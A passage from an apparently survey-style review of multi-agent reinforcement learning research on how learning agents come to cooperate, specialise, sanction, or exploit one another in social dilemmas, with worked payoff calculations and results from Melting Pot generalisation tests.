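Crowding seems to have mattered more than changes in population size. Agents trained in a fixed group of 32 also found the rich spots, though less consistently, and later went back to settling immediately. The researchers chose 32 because populations on the best islands in the Malthusian runs had stabilized near that number. Without that information, a designer would have had to search for a suitable group size. But the agents learned only to avoid one another, so Clamity doesn't show that population growth leads to cooperation.

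### Specialists that help one another

In the second game, Allelopathy, agents ate two types of shrub, each of which slowed the other's growth. An agent earned more for each successive shrub of the same type, but its reward dropped back to 1 when it switched. If the reward rises by 1 each time, as the game's limits suggest, ten shrubs of one type are worth 55 points, while ten eaten in alternation are worth 10. Agents that specialised in one type also helped those that ate the other, by eating shrubs that slowed the other type's growth.

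In one version, both types were equally common. In the other, type A was common but never gave more than 8 points per shrub, while type B was rare and could give up to 250. On the same assumption, an agent would get 820 points from 40 B shrubs in a row, compared with 772 from 100 A shrubs. Leibo and colleagues call this version a social dilemma, because B specialists are better off but both kinds of specialist benefit from having the other around.

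One experiment compared 960 agents of a single species with four species of 240 agents each. The four species earned more in both versions, in total and per agent. A single species' network has to learn both specialities and a rule for choosing between them. Separate species can each gradually specialise in one type of shrub, and the population on each island adjusts to the balance between them.

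This is good evidence that changing populations can help agents divide up work. It is weaker evidence that selfish learners can overcome a social dilemma, because specialising already earns more reward than switching back and forth. Some agents did accept the lower-reward speciality, but probably because there weren't enough B shrubs for everyone.

### When essential work earns nothing

Dividing up work is harder when some of it earns no reward. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, using 100 agents on a grid, each interacting with its eight nearest neighbours. In one game, agents repeatedly choose to be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Hunters earn more than foragers, but only if enough of their neighbours hunt too. Cleaners stop waste from reducing their neighbours' rewards, and soldiers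 stop attackers from taking those rewards, but neither job earns anything. In the other game, herders can graze a shared pasture greedily or considerately, or work for no reward to help the grass grow back.

Selfish independent learners all became foragers in the settlement game, and in the pasture game they grazed greedily until the grass was gone.

The researchers then let agents reward or punish their neighbours. A table specified how much an agent in one role should give to, or take from, an agent in another. These payments only moved rewards around, and nobody could lose more than they had. Every agent followed the same table, which the researchers treated as the group's social norm. Starting from random values, the program made small changes to the table and kept those that increased

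average reward − λ × (number of rules in the table)

where λ sets the preference for simple norms.

When waste was the only hazard, under one resulting norm hunters took 1.45 points from each neighbouring forager and gave 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by hunters would therefore receive 4.8 points, and a hunter with one cleaner beside it would keep 5.4 of the 6 points it earned, so cleaning was reasonably well rewarded. When there were attacks as well as waste, another norm also gave points to soldiers.

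Across the two games, groups with these norms came closest to the best arrangement that a separate search could find. But when the program favoured simple norms, most runs in two of the five versions of the pasture game failed to find norms that preserved the grass. Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded in one version and 7 of 30 in the other.

### Sanctions compared with social preferences

Yaman and colleagues also tested agents with a direct concern for their neighbours, whose reward was

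uᵢ = (1 − Ω) rᵢ + Ω r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the eight neighbours. They tried Ω = 1/2 and Ω = 1. Both kinds of agent did better than selfish ones but worse than agents with sanctions.

The comparison favours sanctions less than it seems to, because neither weight matches the interests of the group. With Ω = 1/2, an agent counts each neighbour's reward only one eighth as much as its own. If cleaning costs it 3 points, its neighbours must gain more than 24 between them before it prefers to clean, although the group benefits once they gain more than 3. With Ω = 1, it ignores its own reward. It counts all nine rewards equally only when Ω = 8/9. The program could adjust the sanctions to suit each environment, while the social preferences stayed fixed, so a better weight might have closed some of the gap.

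### Who pays the cleaners?

In Dong and colleagues' public goods game, cooperation collapsed because agents left others to punish free-riders. This second-order free-rider problem didn't appear in Yaman and colleagues' experiment because the agents couldn't choose whether to follow the norm. They justify this restriction by assuming a further norm that makes everyone sanction as the group requires.

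Without that assumption, the dilemma about cleaning would probably return as a dilemma about paying cleaners. If eight hunters surround a cleaner and one stops paying, that hunter keeps 6 points instead of 5.4, while the cleaner still gets 4.2 and may well keep cleaning. The other hunters have the same incentive to stop paying. Punishing foragers doesn't raise this difficulty, because hunters keep what they take.

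The experiment therefore shows that a suitable norm can lead selfish learners to do work that is not itself rewarded, but not that they would maintain the norm themselves. Selection was also based on the group's average reward, as it was when Wang and colleagues evolved a shared reward network. The process did not keep generating new problems, because the hazards stayed fixed and agents settled into stable roles.

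### How to tell whether the problems get harder

A sequence of new strategies could be a cycle, so researchers need other evidence that later problems are harder. They can have agents from different stages of training play each other. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, such matches would show whether the last hiders could still keep out seekers from every earlier stage or had forgotten how. Baker and colleagues, who relied on other measures, point out that ratings based on these matches can show whether agents are improving, but not whether they have learned something new or become better at an old strategy.

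Kumar and colleagues tested Core War programs against unfamiliar human-written ones, and the results show why it matters whether researchers judge a population or its individual members. Programs trained against a single opponent could collectively beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent.

In a social dilemma, matches between early and late agents can be a misleading measure of progress. A late defector would beat an early cooperator, even though a group of defectors earns less than a group of cooperators. Researchers would also need to compare how well groups from each stage do when their members play each other.

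Transfer tests can show whether agents acquire more general abilities as training continues. Baker and colleagues repeated their five tests with agents from each stage of hide-and-seek. Although the agents' strategies became more elaborate, only the tasks that required navigation and memory showed steady progress. Agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first at locking a box and returning to the start. On the building tasks, agents that had never used a tool did about as well as later ones, and the ability to keep track of hidden boxes was best in the first stage and then declined. Leibo and colleagues' tests on empty maps in Clamity were also transfer tests, although they covered only one skill.

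Researchers can also count distinct strategies. Baker and colleagues did this by tracking how agents moved and locked objects, and Abrantes and colleagues described four stages in the behaviour of competing families. These counts depend on what the observer chooses to record, and a later strategy may be easier to find than an earlier one. Seekers took about 75 million games to find an effective way to counter the hiders' forts, but hiders then needed only 10 million to find a defence. Seekers took another 270 million to learn box riding.

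The number of rules in a norm is another possible measure. In Yaman and colleagues' settlement game, one rule was enough without hazards, two were enough with either waste or attacks, and three to five were needed with both. But the researchers added those hazards, so the extra rules don't show that the agents created harder problems for one another.

### Larger worlds in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have used more complex worlds, but the new problems often come from the world or its designer rather than from other learners. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) adapts a game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight enemies through nine floors. Agents earn points the first time they achieve something, such as making a pickaxe. Points can be individual or shared by all agents.

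After a billion steps of training, groups of every size earned less than 15 per cent of the maximum. Larger groups earned less per agent, and the decline was steeper when agents shared rewards, probably because other agents' rewards add noise to learning. Agents in larger groups also collected fewer resources each, even when they kept their own points, which suggests that they were competing for resources.

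A second version made cooperation necessary by giving a miner, a forager and a warrior different abilities. For example, only the warrior could make a stone sword, but it needed stone from the miner. All three shared their rewards. With one training method, the miner learned to supply stone and the warrior made swords. Independent learners did this less often. But the method that produced the most trade also ended with the lowest total reward, so more visible cooperation did not reliably mean that the group did better.

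*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses "autocurriculum" for a sequence of tasks that another program chooses. A model that can interpret video watches a team fight computer-controlled opponents in the strategy game StarCraft and picks its next battle. In one case, the team had never won but had come close, outnumbering its opponents before losing to the last one. The model kept the team on the same battle, and the team went on to win about 80 per cent of the time. The team-mates share a single reward, so the method tests how well they can learn to coordinate, not whether selfish agents will cooperate.

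In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), language models write strategies for agents that chase or evade one another, so the problems each agent faces come from other learners. Ordinary self-play often gets stuck on a few strategies, so the most promising version keeps a varied collection of strong ones. As in Core War, the agents are opponents with no common interest.

*OpenSocialJax* combines both sources of change. Guo and colleagues vary the hidden rules of Cleanup and Harvest from one episode to the next, and language-model agents play the same version five times. In Cleanup, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove each kind of waste. Once some have learned to clean, others often find they can leave the work to them. This free-riding is a new problem that the agents have created for one another, but it is a familiar one, and nothing suggests that a harder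 one follows.

Rewards in these experiments were fully shared, individual or opposed, so no agent had a partial stake in another's success. Multi-Agent Craftax already supports both shared and individual rewards, so researchers could test intermediate weights on other agents' rewards, including weights based on relatedness, by changing only how the program calculates each agent's reward.

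## Can agents rewarded only for their own outcomes learn to cooperate?

An agent with no stake in its partner's reward can still have a reason to help if the two will meet again. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, and the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner earns b − c in every round, which is worth

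(b − c) + γ(b − c) + γ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that defects earns b once, and after that it can get no more than 0 per round. Cooperating is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

γ ≥ c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, γ has to be at least 1/3.

This condition can be written as γb ≥ c, which has the same form as hb > c, the condition for an agent with an inclusive reward. In both cases the agent gives up c for a benefit of b that it counts at less than full value. An agent with an inclusive reward counts a share h of the benefit its partner gets, while an agent in a repeated game counts a share γ of the benefit it gets itself one round later.

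But a high h makes cooperation better whatever the partner does, while a high γ helps only if the partner's future behaviour depends on what the agent does now. Against a partner that always cooperates or always defects, defecting earns more reward at any γ. Two agents that always defect also have no reason to change, since the first to cooperate would lose c. A high γ can even make agents more aggressive if aggression brings more reward later, as it did for Leibo and colleagues' agents in Gathering.

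### Which cooperative policies are stable?

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out which policies last among independent learners that remember only both players' actions in the previous round. They proved that a set of policies is stable if every action it prescribes earns strictly more discounted reward than the alternative when everyone else keeps to their policy.

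Tit-for-tat fails this test. Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by c now and raises it by b in the next round, even if the partner has just defected. The agent therefore does best to cooperate every time if the discount factor γ is above c/b, so it unlearns retaliation, and to defect every time if γ is below c/b.

Grim trigger passes if γ > c/b, although Geng and colleagues report that it becomes unstable when γ is high and exploration is rare. The other cooperative policy that passes is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After one player defects, both defect once and then return to cooperation. The defector gains c at first and loses b − c in the next round, so defecting lowers its discounted return if γ(b − c) > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must exceed 1/2.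 If b < 2c, no discount factor is high enough.

Cooperation can also be stable when agents observe something other than their partner's last move. The last column below gives the γ required for stable cooperation in the games Geng and colleagues simulated.

| What the agent observes | Cooperative policy | Condition | γ required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' last moves | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
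| The partner's reputation, with probability q | Help partners with a good reputation | γ > c/(qb) | 0.22 |
| The state of the environment | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.33 |

In the reputation game, agents get a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. The 100 simulated agents had to defect against partners with a bad reputation, and learned only whether to help the others. They therefore learned to respond to punishment that was built into the experiment.

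In the environment game, help is worth b_A in good conditions and b_B in poor ones. Any defection leads to poor conditions in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores good ones. An agent that defects saves the cost of helping, c, but loses b_A − b_B a round later, so it doesn't need to know anything about its partner.

This feedback weakens in larger groups. In a version with k players, each defector raises the chance of poor conditions by only 1/k. The game multiplies contributions by r_A in good conditions and r_B in poor ones before sharing them out. Cooperation is stable if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), which gives a limit of about 4.4 players for the simulated values of r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and was less common in larger ones.

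All these simulations used γ = 0.999, far above the thresholds in the table. They show that very patient agents can learn to cooperate, but they don't test whether cooperation breaks down where the formulas predict.

Geng and colleagues also let agents choose among 100 ready-made strategies instead of single moves. The population first defected, then moved through tit-for-tat to a more forgiving version that cooperates about a quarter of the time after a defection. It ended up cycling among this version, unconditional cooperation and a reversed tit-for-tat. The cooperation rate stayed near 100 per cent during this cycle, so cooperation can remain stable even when strategies keep changing.

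### Getting out of mutual defection

Mutual defection is stable too, so agents that start there need some way to leave it. In the repeated game, Geng and colleagues started all agents with a preference for defecting, but the agents still moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Heavy exploration early in training may have helped, but the researchers mainly credit chance variation in the samples from which agents learn. Each update used a batch of 64 interactions, and an unusual batch can make cooperation look better than it is. Quadrupling the batch size halves this variation. In a stag hunt, agents that learned from smaller batches left mutual defection sooner.

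Some apparent cooperation is a side effect of too little exploration. Suppose two identical learners play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and start with high reward estimates for both actions. While they mostly cooperate, they rarely try defecting, so they are slow to learn that it earns a higher reward. When they switch, both defect, their estimates for defection quickly fall, and they go back to cooperating. Geng and colleagues show that this can continue indefinitely if the share of random moves is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 42 per cent with b = 3 and c = 1. A similar effect may explain some of the cooperation among selfish agents in Rosseau and colleagues' network experiment.

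More exploration can help agents learn to cooperate when cooperation earns them more reward. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the partner b = 5 points and loses the cooperator c = 1. Any defection ruins the environment, and both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5 per cent chance at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating for ever with a cooperator is worth 40 points, while defecting once and then cooperating again after the recovery is worth about 16. Against a partner that always defects, though, cooperating loses an agent 1 point and doesn't save the environment.

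Agents in this study receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. If p is the probability of cooperating, let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the agent prefers to cooperate. Learning then follows

dz/dt = D − ηz

where D is how much more the agent expects to earn by cooperating than by defecting, and η is the strength of exploration. With η = 0, preferences accumulate without limit, so an agent that has defected for a long time is slow to change. With η above 0, old preferences fade, and z settles where D = ηz. If D stayed at 3, for example, the agent would end up cooperating 88 per cent of the time with η = 1.5 and 73 per cent with η = 3.

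When the exploration parameter η was raised from 0.5 to 1.5, the share of possible starting policies from which agents reached cooperation rose from about half to all. Still more exploration could undermine cooperation, because it also weakened the agents' preference for cooperating. To learn to cooperate, the agents needed only their own rewards and the state of the environment. But exploration worked because this environment already punished defection. It would not make cooperation more rewarding than defection in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

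### More partners, and more information about them

Retaliation has less effect when an agent can move on to another partner. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learning agents on networks, where they played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent saw only its own rewards and its current partner's previous move. Cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up, and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so a patient agent would do well to cooperate with partners that play tit-for-tat.

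When agents were linked at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2, which gives each agent about six neighbours. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with more neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy several times in a row, which has a similar effect to lowering the discount factor. The finding supports Rosseau and colleagues' decision to keep the average number of neighbours fixed when they varied dispersal.

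The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation, because mutual defection also varied among networks whose agents had four neighbours on average. In these networks, the researchers rewired some links to connect distant parts. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent of interactions when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90 per cent when the average path was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues think defection spreads faster through a network with short paths, although they didn't trace its spread directly.

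In a second experiment, agents could choose their partners from the whole population. The researchers varied how many of a partner's past moves an agent could see, and whether it could see the partner's identity. When agents saw one past move and no identity, mutual cooperation spread quickly. When they also saw the partner's identity, it fell below 30 per cent of interactions. With five or ten past moves, it stayed above 50 per cent even when agents could see identities.

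Being able to identify individual agents seems to help defectors more than cooperators. A defector can pick one victim and learn only how to treat that agent, while a popular cooperator has many partners and has to learn separately which of them to punish. A longer history makes this easier because the cooperator can apply one rule to all partners who behave the same way. But when agents couldn't identify each other, longer histories slowed the spread of cooperation, probably because defectors could tell agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate.

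### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

So far, each learner has treated its partner's behaviour as part of the environment. It could instead take into account that the partner is learning too, and that its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. An early method of this kind was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), from 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ stands for the partner's parameters. A LOLA agent tries to raise

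V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. This step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose behaviour that will teach its partner to cooperate.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that such methods must assume a particular learning rule for the partner, and that this assumption becomes inconsistent if the partner also anticipates the agent's learning. Later methods avoid this by treating many of the partner's updates as one long game, but they need some agents to learn quickly and others slowly.

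Weis and colleagues removed both requirements by using sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of an episode as input. Such a network can adapt to its partner during an episode without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights between episodes, so a single agent learns on both a fast and a slow timescale.

### From extortion to cooperation

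The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. They played half of their episodes against another learning agent and the rest against partners with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities, one for cooperating on the first move and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of a round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

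In the first of three steps, Weis and colleagues trained agents only against the fixed partners. These agents learned to work out a partner's strategy from its moves and switch to the best response within the episode.

An agent that changes its behaviour to get a better result can be extorted. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point but gains 1.6 on average in the next round, so its best strategy is to always cooperate. It then earns 0.6 per round while the extortioner earns 1.2, which is more than the 1 point each would get from mutual cooperation. A partner with a fixed strategy can't be extorted in this way because it doesn't adapt.

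In the second step, the researchers froze one of the adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the reward.

In the third step, two extortioners trained against each other. Each rewarded the other's cooperation and punished its defection, and each could still adapt during an episode, so both cooperated more as the episode went on. Training reinforced this behaviour, and the agents became more cooperative from one episode to the next. Neither agent's reward included the other's, but each acted to make the other cooperate.

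Agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and fixed partners ended up cooperating with one another. Weis and colleagues checked the explanation with two controls, each run with ten random seeds. In one, agents never met the fixed partners and so had no reason to learn to adapt. In the other, agents received their partner's strategy, or a label identifying it as a learner, so they didn't have to work this out during play. Both controls ended in mutual defection. Baker's agents, trained with randomised preferences, also learned reciprocity only if they were uncertain about their partners.

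Weis and colleagues obtained these results with two learning methods. One was a standard actor-critic method, in which each agent learns independently from its own rewards. The other, which they developed, trains the network to predict the agent's next moves, observations and rewards. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and chooses action a with a probability proportional to

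p(a) exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is how likely the network thinks the agent is to take that action, and Q(a) is the reward it predicts will follow. With β = 0.01, an action that promises 10 more points becomes only about 10 per cent more likely relative to the alternative. The network then trains on the resulting games, so small improvements add up over 30 rounds of training.

The evidence for the third step is weaker with the standard method. Pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The standard agent also earned more from its victim, about 1.25 points per round. The agent trained with the new method earned about 0.9, less than it would have got from mutual cooperation.

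The study covers only one two-player game, and it relies on small networks that play 100 rounds as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last one, when its partner can no longer retaliate. The partner would then have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back towards the start.

### Estimating the partner's position

Morri and colleagues avoid shared rewards in another way. As described earlier, their agent adds to its own value an estimate of what it would get in its partner's place:

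Q_coop(aᵢ, aⱼ) = Q(aᵢ, aⱼ) + αQ(âⱼ, aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the agent's action, aⱼ is the partner's, and âⱼ is the agent's prediction of how the partner will respond. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent receives 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection. Over a single round with α = 1, cooperating with a predicted cooperator totals 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting totals 4 + 0 = 4. An agent that gave full weight to its partner's actual reward would reach the same totals. The method is therefore close to a social preference that uses a guess in place of the partner's reward.

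A selfish partner can easily exploit such an agent. Against PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, it earned 0.7 points per round while its partner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second policy, which subtracts the estimate of the partner's prospects instead of adding it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running score of how much its partner's moves have cost it, compared with what it would expect from a cooperator:

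Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ)

where δₜ is the shortfall at step t. When G passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a set number of steps, resets G to 0 and then cooperates again. If each defection added 3 to the score and the threshold was 5, for example, two defections in a row would trigger the punishment.

The table shows the two players' combined reward when both used PPO, and when one used PPO and the other was a switching agent that learned as it played.

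| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO and switching agent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower one. The player who named the lower number also gets a bonus of 2, and the other loses 2, so each wants to name a number slightly lower than the other's.

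Switching helped less in a small two-player version of Cleanup. The combined reward was 14 with two PPO agents, 16 with a switching agent and 18 with an agent that always used the cooperative policy, but these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The PPO agent cleaned most when paired with the switching agent. However, the switching agent punished its partner with a beam that removed it from play for five rounds, and the partner couldn't clean while it was out. Retaliation also doesn't address the problem of dividing up the work, which is much of the difficulty in Cleanup.

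The agent needs its own reward, the full state of the game and its partner's past actions. Both players must have the same set of actions and rank the outcomes in the same order, though their payoffs can differ. Morri and colleagues say that the method doesn't need access to the partner's policy, but their formula for training the agent's policy averages over the partner's true action probabilities. An agent facing an unfamiliar partner would have to replace those probabilities with its own predictions.

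### What an agent needs instead of others' rewards

These studies show that agents can learn to cooperate without receiving one another's rewards, but each method needs something else to link an agent's behaviour to its later rewards. The agent may have to meet the same partner again, its next partners may have to learn what it did, or the environment may have to deteriorate after a defection. Agents that respond to their partners also need some memory, and those in Weis and colleagues' study had to encounter many different strategies in training before they learned to respond.

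If two agents meet once and nobody finds out what they did, a selfish agent has no reason to help, however patient it is. An agent that gives enough weight to its partner's reward still has a reason to help, but it needs a reliable measure of that reward. This is easy to get in a simulation but may not be when the agents belong to different owners. Most of the successes with purely individual rewards come from games with two possible moves, where an agent can immediately see and punish a defection. In Cleanup and Harvest, the clearest successes so far come from agents with social preferences.

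A designer can also combine the two approaches. Suppose an agent has an inclusive reward with relatedness h, and its partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating for ever is now worth (1 + h)(b − c)/(1 − γ), and defecting is worth b − hc once and nothing afterwards. If hb is less than c, so that relatedness alone isn't enough, the agent does at least as well by cooperating when

γ ≥ (c − hb)/(b − hc)

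When h = 0, this is the original condition, γ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, raising relatedness from 0 to 0.2 lowers the required discount factor from 0.33 to 0.14, so a small stake in the partner's reward can make cooperation worthwhile for a much less patient agent.

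## Does the learned cooperation survive new partners, exploiters and changed payoffs?

Most of the agents described so far played their final games with the same agents they had trained with, under the same rules. Agents that train together can come to depend on one another's habits. In Cleanup, for example, one agent might learn to clean while its four partners learn to eat, and the group does well until a stranger replaces the cleaner. A high score at the end of training therefore doesn't show whether the agents would cooperate with anyone else.

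Cooperation can also fail because a partner takes without giving, the payoffs change, or an agent has false information about who its relatives are or how they are doing. An agent that copes with one of these problems may fail at another, so each needs its own test.

### How to test agents with strangers

The usual test for new partners comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). Researchers train a population in a game for as long as they like, then put some of these agents into the same game with held-out partners, which come with Melting Pot and were trained separately. The agents can't learn during the test, and the score is the average reward of the tested agents alone.

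In some tests, the agents being evaluated are residents, meaning they outnumber the strangers. These tests show whether a group's cooperation can withstand a few outsiders. In others, the agents are visitors in a population of strangers and have to fit in with its habits. A third kind of test fills every place in the game with copies of one agent, which exposes free-riders and specialists that depend on others to do the rest of the work.

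The designers gave the strangers special rewards to produce particular habits. In Cleanup, some strangers almost always clean and some never do. Others clean only while at least one or two other agents are cleaning. A fourth type alternates between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. An agent that stops cleaning for good as soon as it sees others free-ride will do badly if these turn-takers start by eating, because it won't take turns with them once they start to clean.

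### Selfish and prosocial agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms in 21 games and tested them in about 85 situations. They also trained prosocial versions, which maximised the group's average reward. That objective weights every player's reward equally, as an inclusive reward would in a group of clones.

The table gives the average reward per tested agent in three of the games. The ranges cover the three algorithms.

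| Game and partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, own population | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two of eight players always defect | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one visitor among seven cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Cleanup, own population | 0 | 37–189 |
| Cleanup, three of seven players never clean | 0 | 4–28 |
| Cleanup, seven copies of one agent | 0–1 | 14–21 |
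| Open Harvest, own population | 16 | 51–66 |
| Open Harvest, two of sixteen players overharvest | 16 | 16–25 |
| Open Harvest, six of sixteen players overharvest | 16–17 | 6–13 |

(In this prisoner's dilemma, agents walk around collecting tokens for cooperation or defection, and play a round when one of them hits another with a beam.)

Groups of prosocial agents did much better than groups of selfish ones, but a few defectors removed most of the advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors cut the prosocial agents' rewards by about two thirds, to slightly less than selfish agents earned in the same situation. In Harvest, two overharvesters among sixteen players caused most of the loss. With six overharvesters, the prosocial agents earned less than selfish ones, probably because they left apples that the overharvesters then ate.

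Cleanup was the exception. Prosocial agents earned little with three free-riders in the group, but selfish agents earned nothing. The prosocial agents also did badly when all seven players were copies of one agent, although copies don't exploit each other any more than the original population did. The best-scoring group's score fell from 189 points to 14. Its members had probably divided up the work in training, with some cleaning and others eating, so seven copies of one member left one of the jobs undone.

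Across the whole suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues say this is because agents that train only with cooperators never learn to deal with defectors. They add that when everyone shares one reward, an agent can't easily tell which part came from its own actions, so some agents learn to do nothing. Selfish agents also did better in a version of Harvest with closed rooms, where they scored 51 to 99 and prosocial agents scored 17 to 28. A single agent can defend a room there, so it has a selfish reason to spare the apples inside.

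But a low score in Melting Pot doesn't always mean that cooperation has failed. A visitor among seven unconditional cooperators scores highest by exploiting them, and selfish agents did that. A prosocial visitor that cooperated would score lower, even though a designer might want that behaviour. Leibo and colleagues also looked at the strangers' rewards, which were higher on average with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones.

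*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish agents overall but better in Cleanup, open Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma. They also did better in the stag hunt, where selfish agents had scored higher in 2021. The tests and the algorithms had both changed, so it's unclear which caused the reversal. In Coins, none of the agents learned to cooperate. Their scores still looked good because the scale ran from the worst agent to the best, and an agent that moved at random did much worse than the rest.

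These results are old. Newer methods, such as training agents against many fixed strategies, give agents a reason to adapt to their partners, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from games with two possible moves.

### The winner that didn't learn

*Melting Pot Contest* describes a 2023 contest that Trivedi, Khan and colleagues organised to find agents that could adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round had 51 situations the teams had not seen. According to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the organisers reported that the winning entry used hand-written rules tailored to the particular games.

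Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the results to find out what the scores had measured. They started from a list of the social abilities that each situation seemed to require, then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's level of each ability from the situations in which it did well or badly. For example, if an entry scores well where nobody needs to cooperate and badly everywhere else, the model gives it a low estimate for cooperation, whatever its total score.

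The top entries were more likely than others to score well in situations that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better cooperators. This is a problem for any contest that ranks agents by average reward, because a team can win by choosing the situations where cooperation matters least. However, the estimates depend on the list of required abilities, which Tešić and colleagues say needs refining.

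*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a newer contest that uses the same principle to test language-model agents with unfamiliar partners.

### An agent that keeps on helping

The simplest way to see why prosocial agents are vulnerable is to pair one with a selfish agent in the benefit-cost game. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose that the first agent adds half its partner's reward to its own. The selfish agent always defects. If the first agent helps, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, so its total reward is

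−1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

If the agent defects too, its total is 0, so it learns to help. After 100 rounds it has lost 100 points while its partner has gained 300. Its learning algorithm receives a positive reward throughout, so training gives no signal that anything is wrong.

A fixed weight on the partner's reward gives the agent no reason to retaliate, because helping is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 more than defecting whether or not the partner cooperates. Giving the agent a memory would make no difference if its partner never changed.

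Retaliation could be worthwhile if it changed the partner's behavior. Suppose that withholding help for one round made the partner cooperate from then on. The agent would give up 0.5 in that round, and its total reward in each later round would rise from 0.5 to 3. Retaliating would then be worthwhile at any discount factor above 1/6. But an agent can learn this only by meeting partners that respond to retaliation, and there are none in a population of unconditional helpers.

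Matching cooperators with one another, as Wang and colleagues did, would protect them as a group, but each would still lose a point whenever it met a defector.

An agent that recognises defectors can refuse to help them, which limits its losses to those it takes while identifying them. In Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, players have different colours, so residents could have learned to avoid the two defectors and play with each other. The prosocial residents' low scores suggest that they didn't. Recognising relatives doesn't solve this problem, because a relative can also defect.

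An agent can reciprocate without a label as long as it remembers what its partner did. An agent that plays tit-for-tat against a constant defector loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards. Even against a forgiving agent, which still helps a quarter of the time after a defection, a partner earns more by always cooperating (2 points per round) than by always defecting (0.75 points).

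How quickly agents retaliate also matters, as two of Melting Pot's tests show. In both, a visitor joined seven strangers, each of which cooperated until others defected against it, then defected against everyone. In the first test, each stranger retaliated after the second defection, and selfish visitors earned between 33 and 52 points. In the second, each stranger retaliated after the first defection, and selfish visitors earned between 28 and 37 per cent less. They still earned far more than prosocial visitors, who got no more than about 10 points. With seven partners, a defector can exploit several before the rest turn against it.

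### When all the payoffs grow or shrink

The rewards themselves may also change, for example because a sensor wears out, prices rise or a designer rescales the scores. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reward or penalise each other in social dilemmas. In one method, MATE, agents send each other tokens worth a fixed number of points. A token worth 1 point can outweigh the gain from defecting when that gain is also about 1 point, but it may be too small if all the game's payoffs become five times as large.

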